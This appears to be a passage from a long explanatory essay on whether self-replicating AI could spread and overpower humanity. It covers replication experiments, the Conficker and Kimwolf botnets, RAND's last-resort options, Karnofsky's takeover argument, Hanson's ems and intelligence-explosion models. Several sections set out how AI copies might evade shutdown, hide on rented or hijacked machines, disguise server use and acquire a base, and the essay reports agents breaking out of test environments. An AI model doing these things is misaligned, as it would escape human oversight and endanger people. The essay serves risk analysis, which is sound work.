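Palisade's researchers call their figure an upper limit. The assumption of unlimited targets would soon fail, because another 12 hours at the same rate would give 169 million copies, each needing a machine powerful enough to run it. A real chain would also have slowed after the first step, because the copies Opus left behind were Qwen models, which were worse at the job.

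At 53 minutes per doubling, people would have almost no time to organise a response. Experts had about six weeks with Conficker, which is long enough to notice a new program, analyse it and warn everyone.

### The Conficker worm

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited, but many owners had not installed it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*, the worm also switched off Windows updates and antivirus protection, so infected computers no longer received the usual fixes.

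Every day, each computer infected with the Conficker worm generated a new list of internet addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of those addresses to send orders. Security researchers analyzed the worm's code, worked out the same lists in advance and arranged for registries to block the addresses or hand them over. About two dozen companies, universities and other institutes coordinated this work as the Conficker Working Group.

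The early versions tried 250 addresses a day. In March 2009 a new version drew on a daily list of 50,000, under more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national, so the group needed help from registries all over the world. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, reports in its *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) that this version also let infected machines communicate directly with one another. A later version deleted itself from 3 May 2009 but left the network connecting infected machines in place. ICANN put the containment period at nearly a year, and the blocking continued after that.

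The Rendon Group reviewed the containment effort in *Conficker Working Group* (2011), with support from the US Department of Homeland Security. Nearly everyone interviewed thought the working group had kept the worm's makers from using the infected computers, according to Chapman (2011), *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*. But Microsoft's $250,000 reward had not led to the worm's author, who was still unknown.

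Removal went much worse. The Conficker Working Group considered the failure to clean infected computers its biggest failure, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Millions of computers were still infected more than two years after the worm appeared, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011). In 2015, Hadi Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million machines still infected, six years after defenders had cut them off from the worm's author. Their comparison of countries found that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

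Conficker was a fixed program that did nothing to most of the machines it infected, and its author had abandoned it. Many copies still survived for years because removing them depended on owners who often didn't know anything was wrong. The number of copies fell mainly as people updated or replaced their computers. If an AI copied itself every 3 days and were removed this slowly, it would spread to nearly every suitable machine.

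### The Kimwolf botnet

Kimwolf, a more recent case, infected the kind of device that Zhou and Freeman had in mind. Its operators hijack Android devices and rent them out, largely for flooding websites with traffic until they fail. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the operators turned to Android television boxes around August 2025. Digital Watch's *Android botnet Kimwolf infects nearly two million smart devices* reports that the Chinese security laboratory XLab later estimated the botnet's size at about 1.8 million devices.

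By 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient could see more than two million infected devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that two-thirds were television boxes with no built-in security, and that the botnet was concentrated in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, which over five months is about one a week, or slower if the operators started with more devices. People may therefore fail to stop a program in time even if it takes days to double.

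In December 2025 defenders tried to take down the servers that controlled the Kimwolf botnet. Its developers changed the program in response, and Unit 42 found the new version on 3 February. On 19 March authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted simultaneously against Kimwolf and three other botnets. With help from about twenty companies and other organisations, they seized domains and servers and targeted the people running the networks. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports more than three million infected devices across the four botnets, but does not give the number cleaned.

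An arrest followed in May. Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV*, compares dismantling a botnet to cutting a puppet's strings. But by the March seizures, the new version had already been running for about a month and used a different method to find its controllers. The devices were also as insecure as before. Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* advises owners to wipe or destroy infected boxes, but few will do so while the boxes still work.

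The U.S. Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes a network of more than 200,000 consumer devices that hackers working for China had infected. The FBI took over the hackers' servers and used them to send the devices a command that disabled the malware. The hackers tried to prevent this and failed. The method is fast and doesn't require device owners to do anything, but it works only on malware that takes commands from a central server.

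### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports tend to use "escape" for several different events. In October 2026, Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, distinguished between breaking in, breaking out and full escape. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Claude Mythos Preview broke out of its test environment, but Anthropic could still turn it off.

People would have to recall copies only after a full escape, when the AI is running somewhere its developer cannot shut it down. An AI can break out of a test environment or break into other computers without fully escaping. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert attributed one such incident to careless engineers, which a company can correct. An open-weight model has nothing to break out of, but it might still need to break into other computers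 to spread.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, examined what might follow a full escape. It considered agents that earn money, for example through online fraud, and spend it on more computing power. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents becoming very numerous, and thought authorities would struggle to shut them down if they hid their computers well. The forecast was about agents more capable than those of 2024, and it came before Palisade's experiments.

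Agents that rent computers can run on as many suitable machines as they can pay for, instead of only badly protected ones. But renting can also make copies easier to remove. A company that rents out computers can stop a copy in minutes once it knows which customer is an AI, and its payment records can lead to other copies. The owner of a hijacked television box can't stop a copy that quickly and has no payment records to trace.

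### What makes AI copies harder or easier to remove

The Conficker worm could do little without new instructions, so cutting it off from its author made it almost harmless, even though a million machines stayed infected. A capable AI agent could decide what to do next by itself. Blocking communications might keep its copies from coordinating, but each copy could still act. People would therefore have to remove the copies from infected machines, which they failed to do with Conficker.

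Unlike the Morris worm, AI copies could also adapt, so a repair that blocked one method might not stop them. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* mentions a June 2026 study of a worm that plans its attack based on what it finds on the network, though the researchers tested it only on an isolated network. In Anthropic's experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model set itself up 45% of the time. When each generation left notes for the next, the success rate rose to between 61% and 84%. A population like this would make copies faster as it spread, but the equation assumes a constant rate.

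Borders also make removal harder. The Decoder reports that in Palisade's four-country demonstration, moving between countries was no harder for the agent than moving within one. Police, however, need cooperation from each country, and against Kimwolf they got it only after the botnet had been growing for months.

AI copies, however, would be much more conspicuous than Conficker. Their weights take up gigabytes, and they need a lot of computing power whenever they work. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so a copy that ran one at full power all day would use nearly 11 kilowatt-hours, more than a third of what an average American home uses in a day. The owner would hear the fans and find that games ran badly. A copy could work less to avoid attention, but it would then achieve less.

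A copy running on television boxes is less likely to be noticed, but one spread across 15 of them, as in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, needs all 15 to work. If people unplugged or cleaned each box after 10 days on average, the copy would lose one about every 16 hours, long before it could set itself up again. If owners left each box alone for a year on average, the copy would lose one only every 24 days and would have time to recover. The record of Kimwolf suggests that many owners would leave their boxes alone.

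Copies would therefore last longest on weak machines, where they can do the least, because machines that could run a very capable model are expensive, fairly scarce and usually wanted by someone. Smaller copies might also have an advantage if several kinds competed for machines. The ecologist David Tilman found that when species compete for one limiting resource, the one that can survive on the least of it wins. The theoretical biologist alexwasburne uses this rule in *A Biologist’s Guide to Self-Replicating AI* to predict that AI models will become smaller and more specialised. A lasting population of such models would be more of a nuisance than a rival to humanity, unless small models become human-level too.

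Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses, write fixes and search networks for copies. They can run the same open-weight models as the copies, usually on better hardware and with the right to change the machines they protect. The Decoder reports that Palisade expects AI agents to eventually dominate both attack and defence, and treats the balance between the two as an open question. AI is likely to help most where an organisation maintains its computers, because even if AI writes a fix for an abandoned television box, somebody still has to install it.

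It is quite plausible that people could not remove every copy of a small model from neglected devices, but less plausible that they could not keep the number of copies low on the powerful machines that matter more. The evidence comes from programs far below human level. A human-level program would be better at finding machines and hiding, and might persuade people to give it a place to run. Each of these would speed up copying or slow removal, but nobody has measured by how much.

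### If ordinary removal fails

People sometimes propose switching off the internet, or something even more drastic, as a last resort. Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. He assumed that an AI had already spread worldwide and was about to cause a catastrophe, and chose measures that one government could in principle take quickly without the consent of others.

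The most violent way to remove the copies is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a vast area. The pulse would affect computers running hospitals as well as those running the AI, and some of the AI's machines might survive it.

The next option, shutting down the internet worldwide, would stop copies from spreading between networks and disable copies split across distant machines. But no single organisation runs the internet, so it has no single off switch. Copies that fit on one machine would keep running, and defenders would lose their usual way of sending out repairs. In the equation, a shutdown would bring *b* close to zero but also reduce *d*. It would also disrupt payments, food deliveries and hospitals, which depend on the internet.

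Vermeer also considered deploying specialised "tool AI" against the rogue AI. This would do far less damage if it worked. But the tool would have to get into millions of computers around the world, many owned by people who had not agreed to it, and it would have to be at least as capable as the rogue AI. People would then need to be sure they could control the tool.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), RAND found that none of the three options is a reliable solution. Vermeer told Vox that people propose such wild options as though they were viable. His study is a reason not to count on a last resort, but it covers only the most extreme measures. Governments would have slower and less destructive ones to try first.

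A government would have to know what was attacking it before choosing any of them. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who or what was responsible was a key need, because the answer would shape the international response. A government might retaliate against a state that had attacked it, but if no state controlled the AI, it would need other states' help in cleaning up their own machines.

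The cheapest measures are those people take before a program spreads. Repairing or replacing insecure devices leaves it fewer machines to move into and makes the remaining ones harder to find. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Zhou and Freeman recommend this but also advise people to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". They compare one possible form of replicator to a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure computers.

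## Whether many human-level copies could overpower humanity

On the slow route, no copy is ever smarter than a capable person. Demski thought one human-level agent would be very unlikely to cause extinction, so any danger has to come from many copies. Karnofsky argued that many copies could be enough if they worked together.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky put aside the question of why AI systems would turn against people. In his essay on Cold Takes, he asked readers to suppose that people, for some strange reason, keep building systems that can plan and do research as humans do, and that cooperate to overthrow humanity. By defeating humanity he meant killing everyone, enslaving them or confining them by force. The argument has five steps:

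1. Copies are cheap. Training a human-level system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run a great many.
2. The copies form a population that starts to rival humanity's, and it grows as they earn money and rent more hardware.
3. They share an aim and coordinate to achieve it.
4. They acquire a safe base, meaning servers and property that people can't or won't shut down.
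5. From the base they gather money, human allies, factories and weapons until they can win.

Karnofsky drew his numbers from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that compares AI systems with brains. He assumed that a human-level system arrives in about 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used to train it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so he estimated that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He thought money and more efficient software could soon raise the number to billions.

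The copies' later growth matters more than their starting number. The United States has about 340 million people and the world's most expensive armed forces, yet few people think it could subdue the rest of the world. Several hundred million copies would start without an army or territory, though they might have the advantage of surprise.

One reader asked whether a company that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. Karnofsky replied that if investors had paid for a speculative project, they would probably pay as much again once it had worked. Anthropic's accounts suggest that an AI company could also redirect computing power it already has. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If a dollar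 buys about as much computing for either purpose, Anthropic could more than triple the number of copies it runs by suspending its research.

A more serious doubt is that the computing power used to train a human-level system might not be enough to run many copies of it. If the system learned as efficiently as people do, that computing power might run only about 20 copies for a year, based on Byrnes's figure for the ratio between training and running.

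The obvious way to stop a hostile population of copies is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky thought the copies could prevent this by setting up what he called an "AI headquarters". They might use money, tricks or threats to get people to rent property for them, so that a human was in charge on paper. They might also make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work while using them for something else. Until they had a base, they would mostly behave well because, like rebels, they would avoid attacks that were bound to fail. Later, the base might have enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

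Karnofsky didn't think people would be safe if they made only a few copies, because most of the world's computing power would then be available to the first system that got loose. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, called this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

### How many copies a cluster can run

The number of copies that a cluster can run at once is roughly

copies = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

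Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, at about two operations each. For a cluster with 3 × 10¹⁹ usable operations a second and a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, running at 10 tokens a second, the formula gives

3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ × 10) = 15 million copies

Ten tokens a second is about seven and a half words a second, so each copy would write about 450 words a minute, roughly three times as fast as people usually talk. Each copy could also work 168 hours a week, so fifteen million copies would put in as many hours as 63 million people with 40-hour jobs.

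The word "usable" matters in the formula because chips run language models at well below their advertised speed. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists measurements of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on servers with eight H100 chips each. At its advertised speed, such a server can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, enough for nearly 20,000 tokens. The highest measured rate was 4,572 tokens a second, or 23% of the advertised speed. At that rate, the cluster in the example would need about 65,000 H100s.

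Long documents reduce the output much further. When each request had 20,000 tokens to read and 2,000 to write, the same kind of server produced only 370 tokens a second. At that rate, the cluster could run about 1.2 million agents instead of 15 million, although storing the results for text they had already read would recover some of the loss. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models what companies pay to run AI, adds that several chips running one model together do less work per chip than one chip alone.

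Memory could limit the number of copies more than computing speed does. Fifteen million copies on 65,000 chips is about 230 per chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy would have less than 0.35 gigabytes for its key-value cache even if the weights took up no space. Epoch AI allowed more than forty times that for 20,000 tokens. With caches of that size, the cluster could hold at most about 325,000 copies, though each could run faster than 10 tokens a second. Engineers also have ways to shrink the cache, which would make room for more copies.

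Fifteen million copies is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, and it assumes that 100 billion active parameters are enough for a human-level mind. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second for each mind is 50 times the one used in the example. At that rate, the cluster could run 300,000 copies, and running several hundred million at once would take about a thousand such clusters.

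### The same calculation for scattered devices

Suppose the copies run on cheap devices in people's homes instead. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* attributes 1.8 million devices to the Kimwolf botnet. If each copy needed 15 television boxes, the botnet could hold 120,000 copies. Each copy would produce 0.39 tokens a second, like the 26-billion-parameter model that Zhou and Freeman tested. The whole botnet would produce about 47,000 tokens a second, as much as 4,700 copies running at 10 tokens a second.

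That model is not human-level, and it uses only about 4 billion parameters per token. If a human-level mind needed 100 billion active parameters, and speed fell in proportion, each group of 15 boxes would produce about one token a minute. All 1.8 million devices together would do the work of fewer than 200 copies, assuming the model fitted on the boxes at all.

Gaming PCs, at up to 74 tokens a second each, would make a far larger population possible.

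| Hardware | Active parameters | Tokens a second in total | Equivalent number of copies at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster with 3 × 10¹⁹ usable operations a second | 100 billion | 150 million | 15 million |
| One million gaming PCs with an RTX 4090 each | 27 billion | Up to 74 million | Up to 7.4 million |
| 1.8 million television boxes, 15 per copy | About 4 billion | 47,000 | 4,700 |

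The claim about widespread hardware therefore depends heavily on which hardware counts as widespread. Gaming PCs could run millions of copies if Byrnes is right that a human-level mind fits on one graphics card, but television boxes could run almost none.

Some hardware falls between these cases. A hobbyist built a cluster from a handful of discarded motherboards and ran a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters on it at about 4 tokens a second, according to HotHardware's *Forget Expensive GPUs, This DIY AI Chatbot Cluster Runs On E-Waste*. That is ten times as fast as the television boxes, with a model three times as large. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) describes a way to run models with hundreds of billions of parameters across computers connected over the internet, even if some of them drop out. Copies can therefore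 use machines that are individually too small for them, but they run more slowly and depend on the connections between the machines.

Hijacked home devices also make a poor base for a takeover, because internet providers can cut off infected customers until they clean their devices. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic* reports that this method removed 92% of Mirai botnet infections in 14 days. However, providers have to be willing to use it, and the Kimwolf botnet still grew to millions of devices.

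The copies would probably do better in a rented server room. At 700 watts per chip, 65,000 H100s draw about 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes, so a company or a government would probably know about them. But at 230 copies per chip, 100,000 copies would need only about 430 chips, an ordinary order for a company that rents out computers, and 100,000 skilled workers could do a great deal. With the larger caches, the same chips would hold only about 2,000 copies.

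### Power stations, chip factories and hired hands

Software cannot repair a power line or replace a failed chip. People run the power stations, cooling systems and factories, and making the most advanced chips requires machines from one Dutch company, ASML. If the copies killed everyone tomorrow, the electricity supply would fail and the copies would stop running soon after.

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could recruit people, operate robots remotely and use military equipment that people had already put under AI control. He compared the copies to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet. This is a good answer to the question of how software could act in the world, because people already do physical work for employers they have met only online, and a copy with money could hire them.

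Supply chains are a harder problem for the copies. To survive after winning, they would need either people who kept working for them or enough robots to replace those people, including the people who make robots. Building that many robots would take years, during which the copies would depend on the people they meant to defeat, any of whom might find out and stop cooperating. Karnofsky's scenario is more plausible if companies have already automated most of this work, because the copies would then only have to take over existing robots.

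Destroying humanity would take less preparation than replacing it, because copies whose aim didn't require them to survive wouldn't need to keep power stations and chip factories running afterwards. A person who wanted mass death could give them such an aim in one sentence. The copies' dependence on this infrastructure is therefore weaker protection against an attack of that kind than against an attempt to rule.

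### Whether the copies would cooperate

Copies of a model start with the same weights but may have different goals. For example, a shopkeeper and her supplier might each use a copy to negotiate a price, and the two copies would work against each other because their instructions differ. Copies with identical instructions can also conflict if each aims to keep itself running, because they would compete for the same machines.

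One reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested that even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance between powerful AIs, because each would push its own goal to the extreme. Karnofsky replied that he saw no clear answer, but thought there was at least a reasonable chance that AIs trained in much the same way would share many goals, or find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people.

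OpenAI's agents acted together when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which shows that large-scale cooperation is possible. But those agents were all taking part in the same evaluation. Copies scattered around the world for months, working for different people or on different tasks, would have less in common.

Identical copies also have identical weaknesses. If a message confuses one of them, it will probably confuse the others in the same situation. People who obtained a copy, which they could download if the model were open-weight, could test it thousands of times to look for these weaknesses. The copies could reduce this risk by training themselves to differ, but they would then be less certain that they all wanted the same things.

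People would have to cooperate too. Karnofsky expected some warning signs before a takeover, but pointed out that people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. The same reader objected that civil wars are fought between people with competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose if AIs took over, so people would have a stronger reason to unite. He did not consider this a strong objection, given humanity's record on other global problems.

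### Defenders with equally capable AI

Defenders can run the same models as hostile copies, and they would have far more computing power than a botnet. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate that AI models worldwide processed between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ tokens a day in mid-2025. That is at least 2,500 times the roughly 4 × 10⁹ tokens a day that the television boxes would produce. The comparison is rough because some counts include input as well as output, but correcting for this would not close the gap.

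Karnofsky thought a balance of power would help little if the AIs had goals in common that people did not share. The AIs' total number and resources would then matter, regardless of which company or government had deployed them. On this view, adding more such AIs as defenders could make things worse, because they might change sides.

Whether they would do so depends partly on where the hostile aim came from. If a criminal gave it to copies of an open-weight model, other copies would not have received that instruction and could help track down the criminal's copies. If the aim came from training, every copy might have it, including those used to protect the servers. Defenders could reduce that risk by using models from several developers, though Karnofsky would reply that similar training may produce similar goals.

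Defenders with equally capable AI could still lose, because an attacker may need to find only one weakness in everything they have to protect. In a pandemic, defenders could use AI to design a vaccine quickly but still need months to manufacture and distribute it. Rival AIs are therefore better protection against attempts to take over computers or money than against a weapon that works before anyone can respond.

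### More workers and more results

On a single project, a million workers usually don't get a thousand times as much done as a thousand workers, so comparing the number of copies with the number of people can be misleading. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 software, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has to spend more time keeping the others informed.

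Some work also has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much extra processors help, gives the limit. If a share *s* of a job has to be done one step after another, and *n* workers can divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

| Share that must be done in order | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | 15 million workers |
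|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

If a tenth of a project has to be done in order, 15 million workers finish it hardly any sooner than a thousand would.

Copies have some advantages over Brooks's programmers. A new copy has all the knowledge in the model's weights and may need no training beyond reading another copy's notes. A cluster could also run fewer copies at higher speed, such as 1.5 million at 100 tokens a second, which would shorten any step that consists of thinking, but not the time spent waiting for a factory to be ready, an experiment to finish or a person to decide.

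A takeover would also involve many separate jobs, some easier to divide among copies than others. Twice as many copies might well break into nearly twice as many companies, or deceive nearly twice as many people, until they ran out of easy targets. Designing a new weapon is much harder to divide up. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would therefore be most effective at fraud, hacking and persuasion. These could win them money and allies, which they would still have to turn into physical power over everyone else.

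### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a world full of cheap human-level copies in which nobody takes over. Engineers in this world learn to scan individual human brains and run them as software before anyone works out how to write a human-level mind from scratch. Hanson calls these emulations "ems". They remember human lives, have human feelings and can do any job a person can do at a computer.

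Hanson mostly applies ordinary economics to ems, which are software emulations of human brains. An employer can copy an em as long as the copy earns enough to cover the cost of its hardware. Competition therefore pushes wages down to about that cost, which is far less than a person needs to live on. Employers copy the most productive workers, so most ems are copies of a few hundred people. Many run much faster than a human brain, and their economy doubles every month or so.

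Ordinary people lose their jobs in this world but not necessarily their property. Those who owned shares or land before the change become rich as the economy grows, while those who owned nothing depend on charity or the state. Hanson expects the ems to mostly leave human property alone, because they rely on the same laws, courts and banks to protect their own. The ems also compete with one another, as firms and cities do, and don't unite against humanity.

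A huge population of copies would not necessarily act together. The copies in Karnofsky's scenario share an aim because he stipulates that they do. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, they have as many aims as the people they came from and the companies they work for, and humans end up with a small part of the world's economy without anyone needing to plan it.

But Hanson's ems are copies of people, and most people have some respect for property and some sympathy for others. A trained model would have these attitudes only if its training produced them. Even among ems, humans would be safe only as long as the ems thought the shared laws worth keeping, because humans would no longer be strong enough to enforce them. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so a person whose wealth stayed the same would end the year with about 1/4,000 of their original share.

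## Whether the software could make itself much more capable

On the fast route, one system becomes far more capable than any person, so it doesn't need millions of copies. I. J. Good thought this would follow once a machine could design better machines. But his argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. Progress speeds up if each improvement adds more research ability than the next one requires. Otherwise it can become very slow, even if software does all the research.

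### Could one project pull far ahead?

Eight years before *The Age of Em*, Hanson debated this question online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a very fast explosion. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson asked readers to imagine being invited to invest in UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved tools to itself and use them to make better ones, until it can undercut most industries in the world. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

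Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart argued that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

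Hanson also listed conditions that help one competitor get far ahead. Quality might depend on a few crucial design choices, or winning one round might make it easier to win the next. Leaks make a large lead less likely, because they let competitors copy whatever succeeds. He thought the gains from farming and industry had been more evenly spread than those from earlier breakthroughs mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

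Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he pointed out that people had invented farming, science and computers but could never use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or getting more hardware. Hanson didn't see why this would give AIs a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

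Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain what was at stake. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. He described three possible outcomes for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one.
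- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over the world economy's mental work, and growth speeds up over a period that gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1).** An AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals far more computing power, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build new chip factories.

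The reactor also shows why delays matter. In 1942 it ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi shut it down. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay in a model of AI research that also covers the gain from better AI and the rising difficulty of further progress. The delay is the time between an improvement and the extra research it makes possible. Improving a large language model may involve months of training, whereas a change to the program around it can take effect the same day.

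So far the industry looks more like Hanson's account. Several companies have models nearly as good as the best, they build on many small improvements, and models that fit on a home computer have matched the leading models' test scores within about a year. But people still direct most of the research, so this doesn't settle what would happen if the software directed it.

### When progress speeds up

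Suppose software does all the research on itself and the hardware stays the same. *Software efficiency* means how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

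1. For efficiency to double once, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

If *r* is above 1, the researchers multiply faster than the work does, and each doubling is quicker than the last. If the first takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

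| r | Time per doubling, compared with the one before | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24 and 48 months | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 3.3 years |

With *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months. Real software cannot keep doubling forever, so *r* must fall at some point, but we cannot use the model to predict whether that will happen after two doublings or twenty.

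The value of *r* also affects whether one project could pull far ahead. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If *r* is 1, the leader's software is always about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If *r* is 2, it is about 1.5 times as efficient after 12 months and about 50 times as efficient after 40. The leaks Hanson describes could still close the gap, but only if the follower copied the leader's work within weeks.

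Researchers have tried to estimate *r* from past progress. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued that an acceleration driven by software alone was plausible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden then used a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about 0.6 times as long at the top. One reader worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence, since half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, found that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fell on both sides of 1, and that the measurements behind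 them were poor.

A simpler way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assumed that both triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, including tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.1, and 1.5-fold a year, which would make it about 0.4. The available evidence is therefore consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

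All these estimates come from years when companies were also making their training runs much larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others showing that new methods have helped large runs more than small ones. If a better method only helps in a larger run, software that cannot get more hardware, such as a program confined to home computers, will benefit less than these estimates suggest.

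### Whether research would run out of computing power

The calculation above treats research as pure thinking. But researchers also have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. How much this matters depends on how easily better thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, a company with plenty of researchers and few chips can still make rapid progress. If σ is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually limits progress.

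In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies respond to such a change by spending a larger share of their budget on computing, they are treating it as a substitute for researchers. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

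They then counted experiments instead of measuring the computing power used, assuming that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even as computing got cheaper. With this change, σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

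The two opposite results come from the same 27 yearly observations, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' spending on experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of spending on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. The two ratios may be based on different definitions, but if the ratio changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong.

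Even if σ is below 1, the limit on the speed-up can be high. Suppose thinking and computing power have equal weight in research, and a company adds unlimited AI researchers but no chips. The standard formula then gives a maximum speed-up of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| σ | Maximum speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |

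Studies of manufacturing have found values of about 0.7, and Epoch AI used one of them to argue that an explosion driven only by software would soon stall. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson disputes the comparison. He notes that such studies typically cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it many thousandfold. The studies also count workers without allowing for new ones being cleverer or thinking faster. And AI researchers can try out an idea on a small model first, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

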